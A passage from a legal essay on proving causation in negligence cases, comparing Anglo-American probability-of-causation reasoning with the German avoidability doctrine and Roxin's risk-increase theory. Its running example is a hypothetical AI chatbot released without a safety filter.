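If the groups are comparable, a risk ratio above 2 therefore guarantees that the probability of necessity is above 50 percent, which is why Tian and Pearl call the courts' use of the doubling threshold conservative. A ratio below 2 does not guarantee that the probability is below 50 percent. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smoking and lung cancer, makes the same point. In case A, the probability that the filter would have saved the neighbour is between 40 and 100 percent. The neighbour has the burden of proof and still loses without further evidence, but the company has not shown that the filter would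 probably not have saved the neighbour.

### When the safeguard does harm of its own

The lower bound is exact if the practice never causes a harm that would not otherwise have happened, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. A filter can violate monotonicity, even though the assumption seems reasonable for a safety practice.

Suppose someone accidentally mixes two cleaning products and asks the chatbot whether the fumes are dangerous. The filter misclassifies the question as an attempt to make toxic gas and blocks the answer, so the person stays in the room and breathes in the fumes. If two of the six injuries that remain in case A happen this way, only four of the original ten are left, so the filter prevents six of the ten. The attributable fraction is still 40 percent, but the probability of necessity is 60 percent, which makes the neighbour's claim stronger than if all six remaining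 injuries were among the original ten.

A court could correct for this by counting accidents and attacks separately, since attacks alone fall from ten to four. But the injuries cannot always be separated. Without the filter, the chatbot may give some attackers a recipe that does not work, while a refusal may send them to a website with one that does. The resulting injuries look just like the ones the filter fails to stop.

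Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give the example of two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while the other cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Either way, 80 percent of patients survive. But the first treatment never kills anyone, whereas half of those who die after the second would have lived without treatment. A judge who saw only the survival rates could not tell which treatment had killed patients.

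The bounds also depend on the groups being comparable. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment that assigned the drug at random, 16 patients per thousand died with it and 14 without it, an attributable fraction of 12.5 percent. But when people chose for themselves, 2 per thousand users and 28 per thousand non-users died. Among 2,000 people, half of whom chose the drug, the experimental rate implies 28 deaths if nobody takes it. The 1,000 non-users already account for all 28, so none of the users would have died without the drug. It must therefore have killed both users who died, which makes the true figure for them 100 percent.

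Tian and Pearl contrived these numbers, but the problem could easily arise with AI. People who seek out a chatbot because it has no filter may behave quite differently from the people in a company's tests.

### Harms that would have come later anyway

The epidemiologists Greenland and Robins (1988) objected in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* that the attributable fraction counts only people who would have escaped the harm for the whole study period. It leaves out anyone who would have suffered the same harm later in that period. They call the attributable fraction the excess fraction when it has this meaning.

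Their main example is a group of former military personnel exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, six in the last five years. Suppose the radiation made every case appear five years early. Without it, only the last six of the 24 would still have been free of the disease after 20 years, so the excess fraction is 6/24, or 25 percent, even though the radiation played a part in all 24 cases. Alternatively, the radiation may have caused six new cases and had no effect on the other 18. Then the excess fraction and the share of cases in which radiation played a part are both 25 percent. Even a perfect comparison group would have 18 cases either way, so the statistics cannot show which account is true.

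The law generally counts hastening a harm as causing it. Gentry notes that a doctor who negligently brings about an early death is still liable even if the disease would eventually have killed the patient. So a court that treats the attributable fraction as the probability of causation may underestimate that probability. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) explains that the fraction and the probability roughly match only if the exposure hastened few cases compared with the number it created.

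Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes how much this matters, because researchers can calculate the risk ratio separately for different periods after the exposure. That helps in some cases, but another example from Greenland and Robins suggests this is not a complete answer. They imagine an exposure that halves everyone's remaining life, in a population whose death rate is constant over time. The exposure then exactly doubles the death rate at every moment, so the risk ratio for each short period implies a 50 percent probability that the exposure caused a given death, even though it hastened every death.

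A filter may similarly delay attackers without stopping them. Suppose that, of ten users who would have injured someone within a week of the release, two still do so that week, and another four find instructions elsewhere and injure someone over the following year. The filter prevents eight of the ten injuries if we count over the week, but only four if we count over the year, as in case A. The neighbour should ask for the shorter period, because the claim is about an injury on a particular day. A court may award less for an injury that would have happened later anyway, but a delayed attack might have injured somebody else, or nobody.

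### Which users are like this one?

An average can also hide large differences between people. Gentry imagines 90 injured patients, of whom 30 are avoidable victims, so the average attributable fraction is 33 percent. The patients belong to four groups with different medical histories, with attributable fractions of 4, 20, 50 and 65 percent. A court that relied on the average would turn away all 90 patients, including those in the last group, whose injuries were probably avoidable.

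The same could happen in case A. Suppose five of the ten injuries come from users who ask for the recipe once, and five from users who reword a refused request until it works. The filter prevents four of the first five and none of the second. It still prevents 40 percent of the injuries overall, but the chance that it would have prevented the neighbour's injury is 80 percent if the attacker was the first kind of user and zero if he was the second. The lawyers will therefore dispute which kind he was, with the neighbour's side arguing that he acted on impulse and the company's side that he was determined.

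Everyone belongs to many groups with different risks, and the statistics do not determine which group to use. This is the reference-class problem. The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark raised it in discussing the swine flu cases, arguing that figures for vaccinated people in general could not account for everything particular to one claimant. Tian and Pearl reply that if a court insisted on every detail, the probability would be zero or one and the "more probable than not" standard would be useless. They think that, under the law, courts are meant to use the most specific features for which reliable data exist.

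That rule is workable for disease, where neither side controls what researchers have studied. It works less well for AI, because the developer decides what to record about its users and so influences which groups a court can distinguish. A company that kept no record of repeated requests should not be able to insist that the attacker belonged to the persistent group.

Gentry proposes two steps for dealing with individual differences. The court first finds the best figure for people who resembled the claimant before the harm, then considers evidence from the event itself. In one illustration, 20 of 100 injuries are avoidable. A pattern of evidence appears in nine of those 20 and in three of the other 80. If a claimant can show the pattern, the probability that the injury was avoidable rises from 20 percent to 9/12, or 75 percent. If the pattern is absent, it falls to 11/88, or 12.5 percent.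 In the neighbour's case, a chat log with a single impulsive request could raise the probability in the same way.

### Can a bare statistic prove an individual case?

Now suppose the neighbour has no chat log and can offer only the 70 percent figure from case B. That figure satisfies the balance of probabilities on paper, but lawyers have long disagreed about whether it should be enough.

The best argument against it is that the figure is not specific to this neighbour. It is the same for all ten victims, so if it proves one claim it proves all ten, and the company will pay for three injuries it did not cause. Justice Brachtenbach took a similar view in his dissent in *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a Washington State case in which a late cancer diagnosis had reduced a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 percent. He wanted facts about the patient that tended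 to place him among the 14 in 100 whom an earlier diagnosis could have helped. Puppe and the American scholar Richard Wright are also reluctant to base liability on purely statistical evidence, according to Gentry.

One can reply that all evidence about causes depends on generalisations. A court believes an eyewitness partly because eyewitnesses with a clear view are usually right, and Tortini points out that doctors use studies of groups to choose treatments for individuals. Rejecting the statistic also leads to more mistakes. A court that accepts it in all ten cases wrongly orders the company to pay three people, while a court that rejects it wrongly turns away seven. Under a standard of proof that treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, the court should accept the statistic.

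Gentry accepts statistical evidence but objects to any fixed cut-off because it can make a company pay too much or too little. A company might have to pay all 80 victims when only 60 of their injuries were avoidable, or pay none of 100 victims when 20 of their injuries were. If no evidence could ever show which victims' injuries were avoidable, Gentry would award each victim part of the loss. If avoidable injuries usually leave evidence, the jury should hear the statistic along with any other evidence, and may count missing evidence against the claimant.

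That last inference needs care in an AI case, because the developer usually holds the chat logs. Counting their absence against the neighbour would be unfair if the company had deleted them or refused to hand them over. If both sides have searched properly and found nothing more, the argument from the number of mistakes seems better, and 70 percent should be enough. If the company has a log that would help show which kind of user the attacker was, the court should look at it before relying on an average.

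## The avoidability doctrine: liability only if care would have prevented the harm

German criminal courts apply the avoidability doctrine, under which a negligent person is liable for a death or injury only if careful conduct would have prevented it. The prosecution must prove this with near certainty, so a 70 percent chance that the filter would have saved the neighbour would not be enough to convict one of the company's managers, though it may be enough to win damages from the company. The leading case is the BGH's 1957 decision on a road accident (BGHSt 11, 1).

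### The lorry and the cyclist

A lorry driver travelling at 25 km/h overtook a cyclist with a gap of 75 centimetres, although traffic law required at least 1.5 metres. The cyclist's head came under the rear wheels of the lorry's trailer, and he died at once. His blood contained almost 0.2 percent alcohol.

Hefendehl (2024) summarises the expert evidence in his Freiburg law lecture notes, *Der objektive Unrechtstatbestand*. The cyclist was too drunk to notice the lorry at first, and when he did, he took fright and swerved hard to the left. The expert thought the accident would probably have happened in the same way even if the driver had left a proper gap.

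The lorry driver had broken the rule on passing distance and killed the cyclist. The BGH did not hold him guilty of negligent homicide, because it could not rule out that the cyclist would have died even if the driver had kept the required distance.

The expert thought a proper gap would probably have made no difference, so the driver would have escaped liability even under a much lower standard of proof. The case matters because, under the court's reasoning, the driver would still have gone free if the expert had said that a proper gap would probably have saved the cyclist.

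### From breach to acquittal

A teaching handout from the Universität Tübingen (2025) explains that the issue is whether the breach of duty caused the death, and not merely whether the act did. A court following the doctrine goes through four steps:

1. It identifies the breach. The driver passed too close.
2. It checks that the accused's conduct caused the result in the ordinary sense. The lorry ran over the cyclist.
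3. It replaces the breach with the compliant alternative and leaves the other circumstances alone. The lorry now passes at 1.5 metres, and the cyclist is just as drunk.
4. It decides whether the cyclist would then have survived. It convicts only if this is nearly certain.

Lawyers often state the last step the other way round. In Hefendehl's summary of the majority view, the accused escapes liability if the result would, with near certainty, have happened anyway. On a literal reading, the lorry driver would be convicted, because the expert said only that the cyclist would "probably" have died anyway. The driver escapes liability because of another rule, *in dubio pro reo*, which requires a criminal court to resolve any remaining factual doubt in favour of the accused. The court therefore had to assume that the cyclist would have died anyway. To secure a conviction, the prosecution has to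 rule out that possibility, which amounts to proving with near certainty that care would have saved the cyclist.

In the goat-hair case (RGSt 63, 211), the owner of a brush factory gave his workers goat hair from China that he had not disinfected, although regulations required it. Workers caught anthrax from the hair and died. It later emerged that the prescribed disinfection might not have killed the bacteria. The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest criminal court until 1945, held that this possibility did not remove the causal link, and that only near certainty that the workers would have died anyway would have done so. The court thus resolved the doubt against the factory owner, whereas under the BGH's later approach it would count in his favour.

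A missing filter is like the missing disinfection in that either precaution would have prevented many of the harms it targeted, but nobody can say for certain that it would have prevented the particular harm that occurred.

### When prosecutors can reach near certainty

The standard can be met, because it requires a court to exclude only serious doubt, not every imaginable alternative. In road accidents, a calculation can sometimes exclude that doubt.

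Hefendehl describes a driver who approached a junction at 140 km/h where the limit was 100. Another driver failed to give way, and the speeding driver braked 35 metres away, too late to stop. At 100 km/h he would still have needed at least 77 metres to stop, but he would have arrived 0.3 seconds later, and by then the other car would have left his lane. Nobody disputed this arithmetic, and the BGH held that a speeding driver is responsible in such a case. Hefendehl doubts that speed limits exist to produce this kind of lucky timing.

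No one can make a comparable calculation of how a drunk man reacts to a lorry. The missing filter raises both kinds of question, because engineers can measure how often such a filter blocks a request but can't calculate how a refused user would have reacted.

The accused cannot rely on the fact that the same carelessness usually does no harm. A lorry carrying concrete slabs took a bend at 40 km/h, and a slab flew off and killed a pedestrian. Other lorries had taken the bend at that speed without incident. Hefendehl explains that this is irrelevant because it shows only that careless driving sometimes ends well, whereas at walking pace the slab would almost certainly have stayed on the lorry. Similarly, a manager could not defend the missing filter by pointing to other companies that had released chatbots without one and injured nobody.

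An accused person also cannot rely on a substitute cause that never took effect. In one case a man crashed in fog and his car overturned in the overtaking lane. He climbed out unhurt, but a speeding second driver hit the wreck and knocked it into him. A third car then ran into the second. If the second driver had stopped in time, the third car would have pushed the second into the wreck and injured the man anyway. Hefendehl says the second driver is still responsible, because his own breach caused the injury.

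This supports Puppe's view that a company should not escape liability by arguing that the user would have got the instructions from another careless company's chatbot. But it fits awkwardly with the third step, because the third driver was as much part of the circumstances as the cyclist's drunkenness. One difference is that the cyclist's swerve was part of the accident that killed him, while the third car played no part in the injury.

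The German case closest to a missing evaluation concerns a dentist. He gave a general anaesthetic to a 17-year-old who had told him she had something wrong with her heart, and she died of heart failure. A careful dentist would first have sent her to a clinic for an examination. But the examination would not have found the defect, and she would almost certainly have died under the anaesthetic a few days later. Hefendehl concludes that the dentist shortened her life by those few days but is not liable for her death. The duty to examine patients exists to discover dangers, not to postpone a death by the length of the examination. The same reasoning would protect an engineer who skipped an evaluation that would have missed the fault.

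### Why demand so much?

The case for the doctrine begins by comparing two lorry drivers. One leaves a proper gap when passing the drunk cyclist and the other does not, but the cyclist would swerve under either lorry. The second driver deserves blame for passing too close. However, also convicting him of homicide would punish him for a death he could not have prevented by leaving the gap the law required.

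The wording of the law also supports the doctrine. The German offences of negligent homicide and negligent bodily injury apply to people who cause the harm through negligence. Hefendehl records the argument that a court can find this only if there is no serious doubt that lawful conduct would have prevented the harm. Without the doctrine, courts would also wrongfully convict more people. In case B, the filter would have prevented seven injuries in ten, so if courts convicted a manager for every injury, three convictions in ten would be for injuries the filter would not have prevented.

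Critics reply that the doctrine rewards people for omitting unreliable precautions. A factory owner who skips disinfection is guilty of a worker's death if disinfection always works, but if it works only seven times in ten, he is not guilty of any of the deaths, even though disinfection would have prevented most of them. The objection is serious for AI because users get round many safeguards. A manager who never installed a filter could call researchers to testify how easily people defeat filters. Claus Roxin would remove this advantage by convicting even the lorry driver, on the ground that passing too close made the death more likely.

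Defenders of the doctrine can answer that the state does not need a homicide charge to punish carelessness. German law, for example, punishes driving while unfit through drink, whether or not anyone is hurt. Such offences give people a reason to take precautions that work only some of the time. They also treat careless people alike, whether they were lucky or not. On this view, a court that convicts someone of homicide for increasing a danger turns an offence of causing harm into an offence of creating danger, which only the legislature may do.

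That answer is persuasive for road traffic, where the legislature has created the necessary offences, but weaker for AI. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act allow penalties against companies that neglect certain safety duties, but neither makes it a crime for a manager to release a chatbot without a filter. Where no such offence exists, the objection still holds, because someone who omits an imperfect safeguard may face no criminal penalty, however many people are hurt.

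### The same question in a civil court

English civil courts also compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken care, but they require less proof. The standard illustration is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1968). Three night watchmen came to a hospital's casualty department, vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty did not examine them and told a nurse to send them home to see their own doctors. One of the watchmen, William Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later.

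The judge found the doctor negligent. But even with prompt attention, the hospital would probably not have diagnosed the poisoning and given an antidote in time. The widow's claim failed because she had not shown, on the balance of probabilities, that proper care would have saved her husband.

Barnett's doctor and the lorry driver were both careless, and both escaped liability because care might well have changed nothing. The two legal systems would have reached different results if the evidence had been more favourable to the victims. If treatment had given Barnett a 70 percent chance of survival, his widow would have won, but a German prosecutor with the same evidence would have failed.

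The neighbour's three cases show where the standards differ. The table assumes that the company should have used the filter, that the claimant or prosecutor can prove everything except causation, and that the injury figures are the only evidence on that point.

| Case | Injuries per million uses, without and with the filter | Share prevented | English or American civil claim | German prosecution of a manager |
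|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 6 | 40% | Fails | Fails |
| B | 10 and 3 | 70% | Succeeds | Fails |
| C | 10 and 0.1 | 99% | Succeeds | May succeed |

The outcome of Case C is uncertain because near certainty has no fixed percentage. The judge has to be convinced that the filter would have prevented this particular injury, and one injury in a hundred would have happened despite it. A chat log might settle the matter. If it shows a single impulsive request, the remaining doubt looks merely theoretical. If it shows a persistent attacker, the judge has a concrete reason to think the filter would not have prevented this injury.

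The rule on doubt also affects how a court should read the statistics. In case B, an experiment would put the probability of necessity between 70 and 100 percent. In a prosecution, the court has to work from the lower figure unless there is other evidence.

Near certainty is even harder to reach when the developer skipped an evaluation, because the prosecutor must prove all three steps from the test's finding to the prevented injury. If each step is 95 percent likely given the one before, the combined probability is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. To reach 99 percent overall, each step would have to be about 99.7 percent likely. A German court might be that sure about what a test would have found, but seldom about what decision would have followed.

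### Permissible risk and the individual developer

No filter stops every misuse, so a prosecutor must first show that the developer went beyond the risk the law accepts, which criminal lawyers call permissible risk. Sachoulidou defines it in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (2024) as the small risk that remains even when people take all appropriate precautions, and that society tolerates because the activity is useful. Hefendehl's example is a woman who persuades her rich aunt to take a flight, hoping the plane will crash. If it does, the woman is not responsible for her aunt's death, because the law permits the ordinary risk of flying.

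If reasonable care requires only the filter, the permissible risk in case A would be the six injuries per million uses that occur even with it. A manager who installs the filter commits no offence when one of those six injuries occurs. If the manager leaves it out, there are ten injuries per million uses, and nobody can tell which six would have happened anyway. Under the avoidability doctrine, the manager is not liable for this injury because it may be one of the six.

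Setting the limit is difficult for a new technology. Sachoulidou points out that legislators must balance innovation against safety before society has become used to the risks, and that AI is developing faster than they can respond. She would accept the remaining risk only if developers keep closely to the state of the art, and she suggests that they may also need to monitor their products after sale. The opening chapter of *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (2024), edited by Gless and Whalen-Bridge, warns against standards so strict that they discourage useful products. It allows that treating the release of an unpredictable robot as negligent in itself might be reasonable when such robots first reach the market. In the long run, it favours strict licensing and civil compensation over punishing people merely for developing and selling robots that learn.

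Criminal negligence also depends on what the individual defendant was able to do. Hefendehl's *Fahrlässigkeitsdelikte* (2023) gives the example of a learner on a first driving lesson who presses the clutch before the brake and hits a pedestrian. The learner falls short of the care that civil law expects of every driver, but commits no crime because he or she could not have done better. A junior engineer who lacked the training to recognise a dangerous gap in a safeguard might have the same defence, though the manager who assigned the work might not.

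Under German law, a developer may be responsible even if the user made the gas deliberately. Hefendehl describes a father who kept guns and ammunition in an unlocked cabinet, from which his mentally ill son took a pistol. The son killed fifteen people and then himself. Most lawyers think the son's crime did not clear the father, because the rules on storing guns exist partly to prevent deliberate killings by others. The courts also found that the father could have foreseen the danger, since he knew about his son's illness and violent fantasies. A duty to filter dangerous requests likewise exists to prevent deliberate misuse, so the user's intent should not by itself clear the developer. It would be harder to show that an engineer who had never heard of the user could have foreseen the attack.

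### Do criminal lawyers discuss the missing link?

Some writers on AI mention causation only in general terms. Sachoulidou expressly leaves aside the different legal tests for it, but warns that unpredictable systems may make the link between a person's mistake and the harm impossible to prove. She would rather accept a gap in responsibility than have courts fill it with an oversimplified idea of cause. *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* includes a chapter by Marta Bo on the link between programming and the harm that self-driving cars and autonomous weapons cause. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is based on German criminal law, covers causation alongside permissible risk.

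To convict a developer who made mistakes in designing a model, choosing its training data or checking its safety, a court must establish how the system would have behaved if the developer had done the work properly. Fateh-Moghadam (2019), in *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht*, considers this especially difficult for machine learning, because even experts often can't explain why a system behaves as it does.

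Another scholar, Yuan, had suggested that computer simulations could make the link easier to prove. Fateh-Moghadam finds this perhaps too optimistic, but thinks it points in the right direction and that a serious science of machine behaviour could help. His caution is more convincing when the developer trained the model on bad data than when it only left out a separate filter. With bad data, a court would have to imagine a different model, which may behave differently in many ways. Engineers can add a missing filter to the same model and observe the result without explaining how the model works.

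Eric Hilgendorf, a German criminal lawyer, has proposed a new offence that would avoid the problem. It would punish people who put dangerous AI systems on the market without sufficient safeguards, if harm then occurs. The prosecution would not have to prove that better safeguards would have prevented the harm. In the neighbour's case, a manager could be guilty even if the filter would have stopped only four such injuries in ten.

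Fateh-Moghadam objects that this would remove an essential limit on liability for negligence. He points out that the same link is often hard to prove in trials of doctors, and that nobody regards the resulting acquittals as an intolerable gap in the law. The comparison is fair but limited, because acquitted doctors can still face a long-established system of professional discipline, and there is no equivalent for AI engineers.

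Another problem with Hilgendorf's proposal is that it would make punishment depend on an injury that may be unrelated to the missing safeguard. If two managers released equally unsafe chatbots, only the one whose chatbot happened to be involved in an attack would face trial. A law that punished the unsafe release itself would treat them alike. Fateh-Moghadam would accept such offences only in particular fields, and gives the example of selling autonomous care robots without special approval. Sachoulidou is more open to new legislation, but fears that a broad offence could hold back useful systems and criminalise too much conduct.

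## Risk-increase theory: liability for making the harm more likely

The influential German criminal lawyer Claus Roxin thought that the lorry driver was guilty of the cyclist's death. In a 1962 article, he proposed holding careless people responsible for a death if their carelessness made it more likely, even if care might not have prevented it. This could make the manager who left out the filter guilty even in case A, where the filter would have prevented only four injuries in ten.

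### Objective attribution

Roxin's proposal became part of objective attribution, a general theory of when a result counts as someone's doing. He laid the theory's foundations in a 1970 essay. Lawyers need such a theory because causation alone would make too many people responsible. A shopkeeper who sells a knife helps to cause the stabbing a customer later commits with it, but nobody would call the shopkeeper a killer. Under the formula that Hefendehl teaches, a court attributes a result to people only if they created a danger that the law disapproves of and that danger materialised in the result.

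Two of his examples show why both parts matter. In the first, a man throws a brick at someone's head, and a bystander knocks his arm so that the brick hits the victim's shoulder instead. The bystander helped cause the shoulder injury but made the victim safer, so he created no forbidden danger. In the second, someone shoots a victim, who then dies because the ambulance crashes for reasons unrelated to the wound. The shooter created a forbidden danger, but the victim died from a different one.

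*Das Strafrecht nach Claus Roxin* (Greco, 2025), a tribute by a former student and co-author, explains that Roxin started from the purpose of criminal law. If the law exists to protect interests such as life and health, it should forbid conduct that endangers them. Greco writes that this way of thinking has prevailed. Scholars still disagree about when a forbidden danger has "materialised". Most German scholars require near certainty that lawful conduct would have prevented the result. Roxin and Greco think it is enough that lawful conduct would have reduced the risk.

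### The cyclist again

A court applying the theory compares the risk that the accused's conduct created with the risk that would have remained if the accused had acted lawfully. If the conduct created a higher risk, the court attributes the result to the accused. In the notation used for the filter, the condition is p1 > p0.

To use invented figures, suppose that passing this cyclist at 75 centimetres carried an 80 percent risk of killing him, and passing at 1.5 metres would have carried a 60 percent risk. He would probably have died either way, as the expert thought, and the attributable fraction is only 25 percent. Under the risk-increase theory, the driver is still responsible for the death because passing so closely raised the risk by 20 percentage points.

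According to Hefendehl, the driver would still escape liability if the cyclist would certainly have died even if the driver had kept his distance, or if the court doubts whether the narrow gap raised the risk at all. That doubt, too, counts in the driver's favour.

The cyclist's case may be an example of the second situation. Leu's *Kritik der objektiven Zurechnung* (2022), a Swiss study of objective attribution, reports a doubt raised by the criminal lawyer Gerhard Seher. The cyclist was so drunk that he might have been just as likely to swerve under a lorry passing at the proper distance. If the court cannot rule out that the risk was 80 percent at both distances, it has to acquit the driver even under Roxin's theory.

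### Which facts count?

Whether the narrow gap raised the risk depends on which facts the court considers. A driver coming up from behind may see only a man on a bicycle, and a wider gap is plainly safer for an ordinary cyclist. The narrow gap therefore clearly raised the risk if the court considers only what could be known beforehand, but the increase is doubtful if it considers all the facts, including the later blood test.

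Leu illustrates the difference with a train. Someone diverts it from a track that looks passable onto one visibly buried by rocks, and it crashes. It turns out that rocks had buried the first track too. Judged beforehand, the diversion made a crash more likely, but judged afterwards it made no difference. According to Leu, Roxin and Greco would reassess the risk in light of the later facts and would not attribute the crash to the person who diverted the train. Bernd Schünemann, a student of Roxin's, similarly asks whether the rule the accused broke still looks like a sensible way to reduce the risk once the facts are known.

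Facts discovered later should also count when judging the filter. Suppose the filter a careful company would have used is later found to have a fault that would have let through every question about this gas. Leaving it out looked dangerous at the time, but it did not increase the danger to the neighbour.

It is difficult to decide how many facts a court should consider when it compares the risks. If it knew everything about the cyclist's reflexes, or about the user's mood and determination, it would know whether care would have prevented the harm. The risk with care would then be either zero or 100 percent, and comparing risks would be the same as applying the but-for test. In *Rechtmäßiges Alternativverhalten und seine Auswirkungen auf die Erfolgszurechnung im Strafrecht* (1991), Erb rejects a risk increase judged afterwards as a test for attribution, because he regards certainty and probability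 as two ways of looking at the same situation. In *Kausalität und Pflichtwidrigkeitszusammenhang beim fahrlässigen Erfolgsdelikt* (1992), Toepel goes further and maintains that a defensible risk-increase theory must reach the same results as a test of whether the breach caused the harm.

Toepel's claim seems too strong for cases with limited evidence. If no chat log survives in case A, the court has only the injury rates, ten per million uses without the filter and six with it. The manager is then guilty if increasing the risk is enough, but not if the prosecution has to show that the filter would have prevented this injury.

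### How much of an increase?

The basic test sets no minimum for how much a precaution must reduce the risk. A filter that cut injuries from 10 per million uses to 9.9 would have prevented only one injury in a hundred, yet a manager who left it out would be responsible for all of them, which few people would think fair. Roxin's own argument concerns precautions that clearly improve the chance of avoiding harm, which suggests that trivial ones should not count.

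Requiring a substantial increase in risk would remove the most absurd results, but courts would then have to define "substantial". If they required the risk to double, they would convict people of negligent homicide on the balance of probabilities. A lower threshold, such as an increase of a quarter, would be arbitrary. According to Hefendehl, critics also complain that the theory gives judges no way to tell when conduct has measurably raised a risk. This is a serious problem with a frightened cyclist, whom nobody can test at two distances, but less so with a filter, because engineers can run the same requests with and without it.

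### Does the theory evade the rule on doubt?

Critics most often object that the theory denies the driver the benefit of the doubt about whether a wider gap would have saved the cyclist.

Leu points out that if a court took the majority's rule literally and acquitted only when the victim would almost certainly have died anyway, the results would be much the same as under Roxin's theory. One could instead leave the degree of proof out of the rule and apply the ordinary principle on doubt, which would usually lead back to the avoidability doctrine.

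Roxin's supporters answer that their theory changes what the prosecution must prove but keeps the standard of proof. On their view, the prosecution must prove that the breach raised the risk, and if there is doubt about that, the court must still acquit. Greco adds that the objection assumes its conclusion, because the dispute is about whether the prosecution must prove avoidability or increased risk.

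This answer is logically sound, since a legal system could define responsibility for a death in terms of increased risk without abandoning the rule on doubt. But it gives no reason to adopt that definition, and for that Roxin relies on policy. He argues that the law must require precautions even where they only improve the odds. A surgeon performing a dangerous operation should not be free to work carelessly because the patient might have died even with the best care.

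Leu accepts the aim of Roxin's policy argument but not its conclusion, drawing on Wolfgang Frisch and Seher. The fact that a precaution is well worth requiring does not make a particular death attributable to the person who omitted it. Frisch doubts that courts teach the public much about care by punishing people for deaths that the courts cannot convincingly trace to carelessness. Seher points out that negligent homicide and negligent injury are offences meant to protect people from harm, not to enforce rules of care. Roxin's argument is therefore strongest where carelessness may carry no other penalty, as with AI developers.

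Günter Stratenwerth defended the theory on the different ground that nobody could ever find out what the cyclist would have done, because his reaction depended on his free will. Stratenwerth thought that the rule on doubt did not apply to facts that are unknowable in principle. Günther Jakobs replied that this is no reason to resolve the doubt against the accused. Seher adds that if nobody can know how the cyclist would have reacted to a wider gap, nobody can know whether the narrow one raised the risk. The driver would then be liable just because he broke a rule and an unexplained accident followed.

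Jakobs's reply is convincing, but Seher's goes too far. One can know how often people do something without knowing what a particular person would have done. A company may have good figures for how many users give up when refused, even if it cannot say whether a particular user would have given up if refused.

### Harm or mere danger?

Critics also say that Roxin turns offences of causing harm into offences of creating danger, because the prosecution needs to prove only that the driver endangered the cyclist.

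Roxin's supporters reply that a court always attributes harm through a danger that the accused created, even in a plain case of murder. Roxin still requires a death or an injury in which the danger materialised, whereas an offence of endangerment requires only that someone was in danger. Greco thinks this objection, like the one about doubt, assumes the answer to the disputed question.

The reply shows that the two kinds of offence remain formally different, but it is less successful in addressing the critics' concern about whether the harm has anything to do with the breach. As with Hilgendorf's proposed offence, the injury that leads to a conviction may be unrelated to the missing filter, and in case A it would be unrelated six times in ten.

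### Can a court split a risk into two parts?

It seems we can say that the forbidden danger materialised only if we know that the forbidden part of the risk caused the harm. The law permits the risk of passing a cyclist at 1.5 metres. If the cyclist might have died from that risk alone, the permitted risk may have killed him, and the extra risk from passing closer may have had no effect. In case A, the six injuries that a filter would not prevent likewise belong to the permitted risk.

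Roxin's supporters treat the risk as indivisible, rather than as a permitted risk alongside a forbidden one. On their view, a driver who passes a cyclist too closely creates a single risk, all of which is forbidden because it exceeds the limit. If the cyclist dies, that forbidden risk has materialised. Erb lists this indivisibility as one of the theory's three main justifications. The other two are that the accused raised the risk above the permitted level and that the rule of care would have served its purpose in the particular case.

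It is reasonable to call the risk from the lorry indivisible, since no part of its path can be singled out as the permitted part. But if the whole risk is forbidden, the driver seems to be responsible even when the cyclist would certainly have died anyway, and Roxin does not accept that. His supporters can reply that the driver did not raise the risk in such a case, but that reply depends on comparing the risks, and indivisibility adds nothing to it.

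The risks from a chatbot are also sometimes divisible. Suppose again that half of the injuries in case A come from persistent users, whom the filter never stops. If a log shows that the neighbour's attacker was persistent, leaving out the filter did not raise the risk from him. It would be artificial to hold the manager responsible by treating the risk from all users as indivisible.

### A minority view

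Besides Roxin, Greco and Stratenwerth, the theory's supporters include Hans-Heinrich Jescheck and Thomas Weigend, who wrote a leading textbook, according to a teaching handout from the Universität Tübingen (2024). Leu counts Schünemann as a supporter with reservations. The supporters' main objection to the avoidability doctrine, as the handout reports it, is that the doctrine restricts liability too far, because one can so often imagine that the harm would have happened anyway.

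Others are harder to place on either side. Erb classes Frisch as a defender of a restricted avoidability doctrine. Jakobs rejects the comparison with lawful conduct as a general test and analyses these cases as a competition between risks. Puppe's *Brauchen wir eine Risikoerhöhungstheorie?* ("Do we need a risk-increase theory?", 2001) appeared in a volume honouring Roxin. Her own test is whether the breach belongs in the causal explanation of the harm, but Leu sees her leaning towards the risk-increase theory in a 1983 article, for cases where it is impossible in principle to discover what would have happened.

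German courts have not followed Roxin. The BGH acquitted the lorry driver and held in the ice-rink case that an increased risk was not enough. Leu reports that Swiss courts also require near certainty. According to Hefendehl, German courts do not even use objective attribution for intentional crimes, and instead ask whether the accused's intention covered the way the harm came about. So a German prosecutor could not get the manager convicted today on evidence that the missing filter merely raised the risk.

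### The three cases

When injury figures are the only evidence, the rules require very different increases in risk. A civil claimant must show that the risk with the breach (p1) was more than twice the risk without it (p0). Under the avoidability doctrine, a prosecutor must show that p1 was at least 100 times p0, if near certainty means 99 percent. Under Roxin's theory in its simplest form, any increase in risk is enough.

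The last column of the table assumes that a court convicts a manager for each of ten injuries and that the filter never causes an injury itself.

| Case | Injuries per million uses, without and with the filter | Avoidability doctrine | Risk-increase theory | Convictions in ten for injuries the filter would not have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 6 | Not guilty | Guilty | 6 |
| B | 10 and 3 | Not guilty | Guilty | 3 |
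| C | 10 and 0.1 | May be guilty | Guilty | 0.1 |

The theory is easiest to accept in case C, where the avoidability doctrine may lead to the same verdict, and hardest in case A. Case B is the real test because the avoidability doctrine leaves nobody responsible for seven preventable injuries, while the risk-increase theory produces three undeserved convictions. In criminal law, avoiding undeserved convictions matters more, which is a good reason for courts to keep the avoidability doctrine. That reason is weaker in civil cases, where English courts have, in exceptional circumstances, accepted an increased risk as enough.

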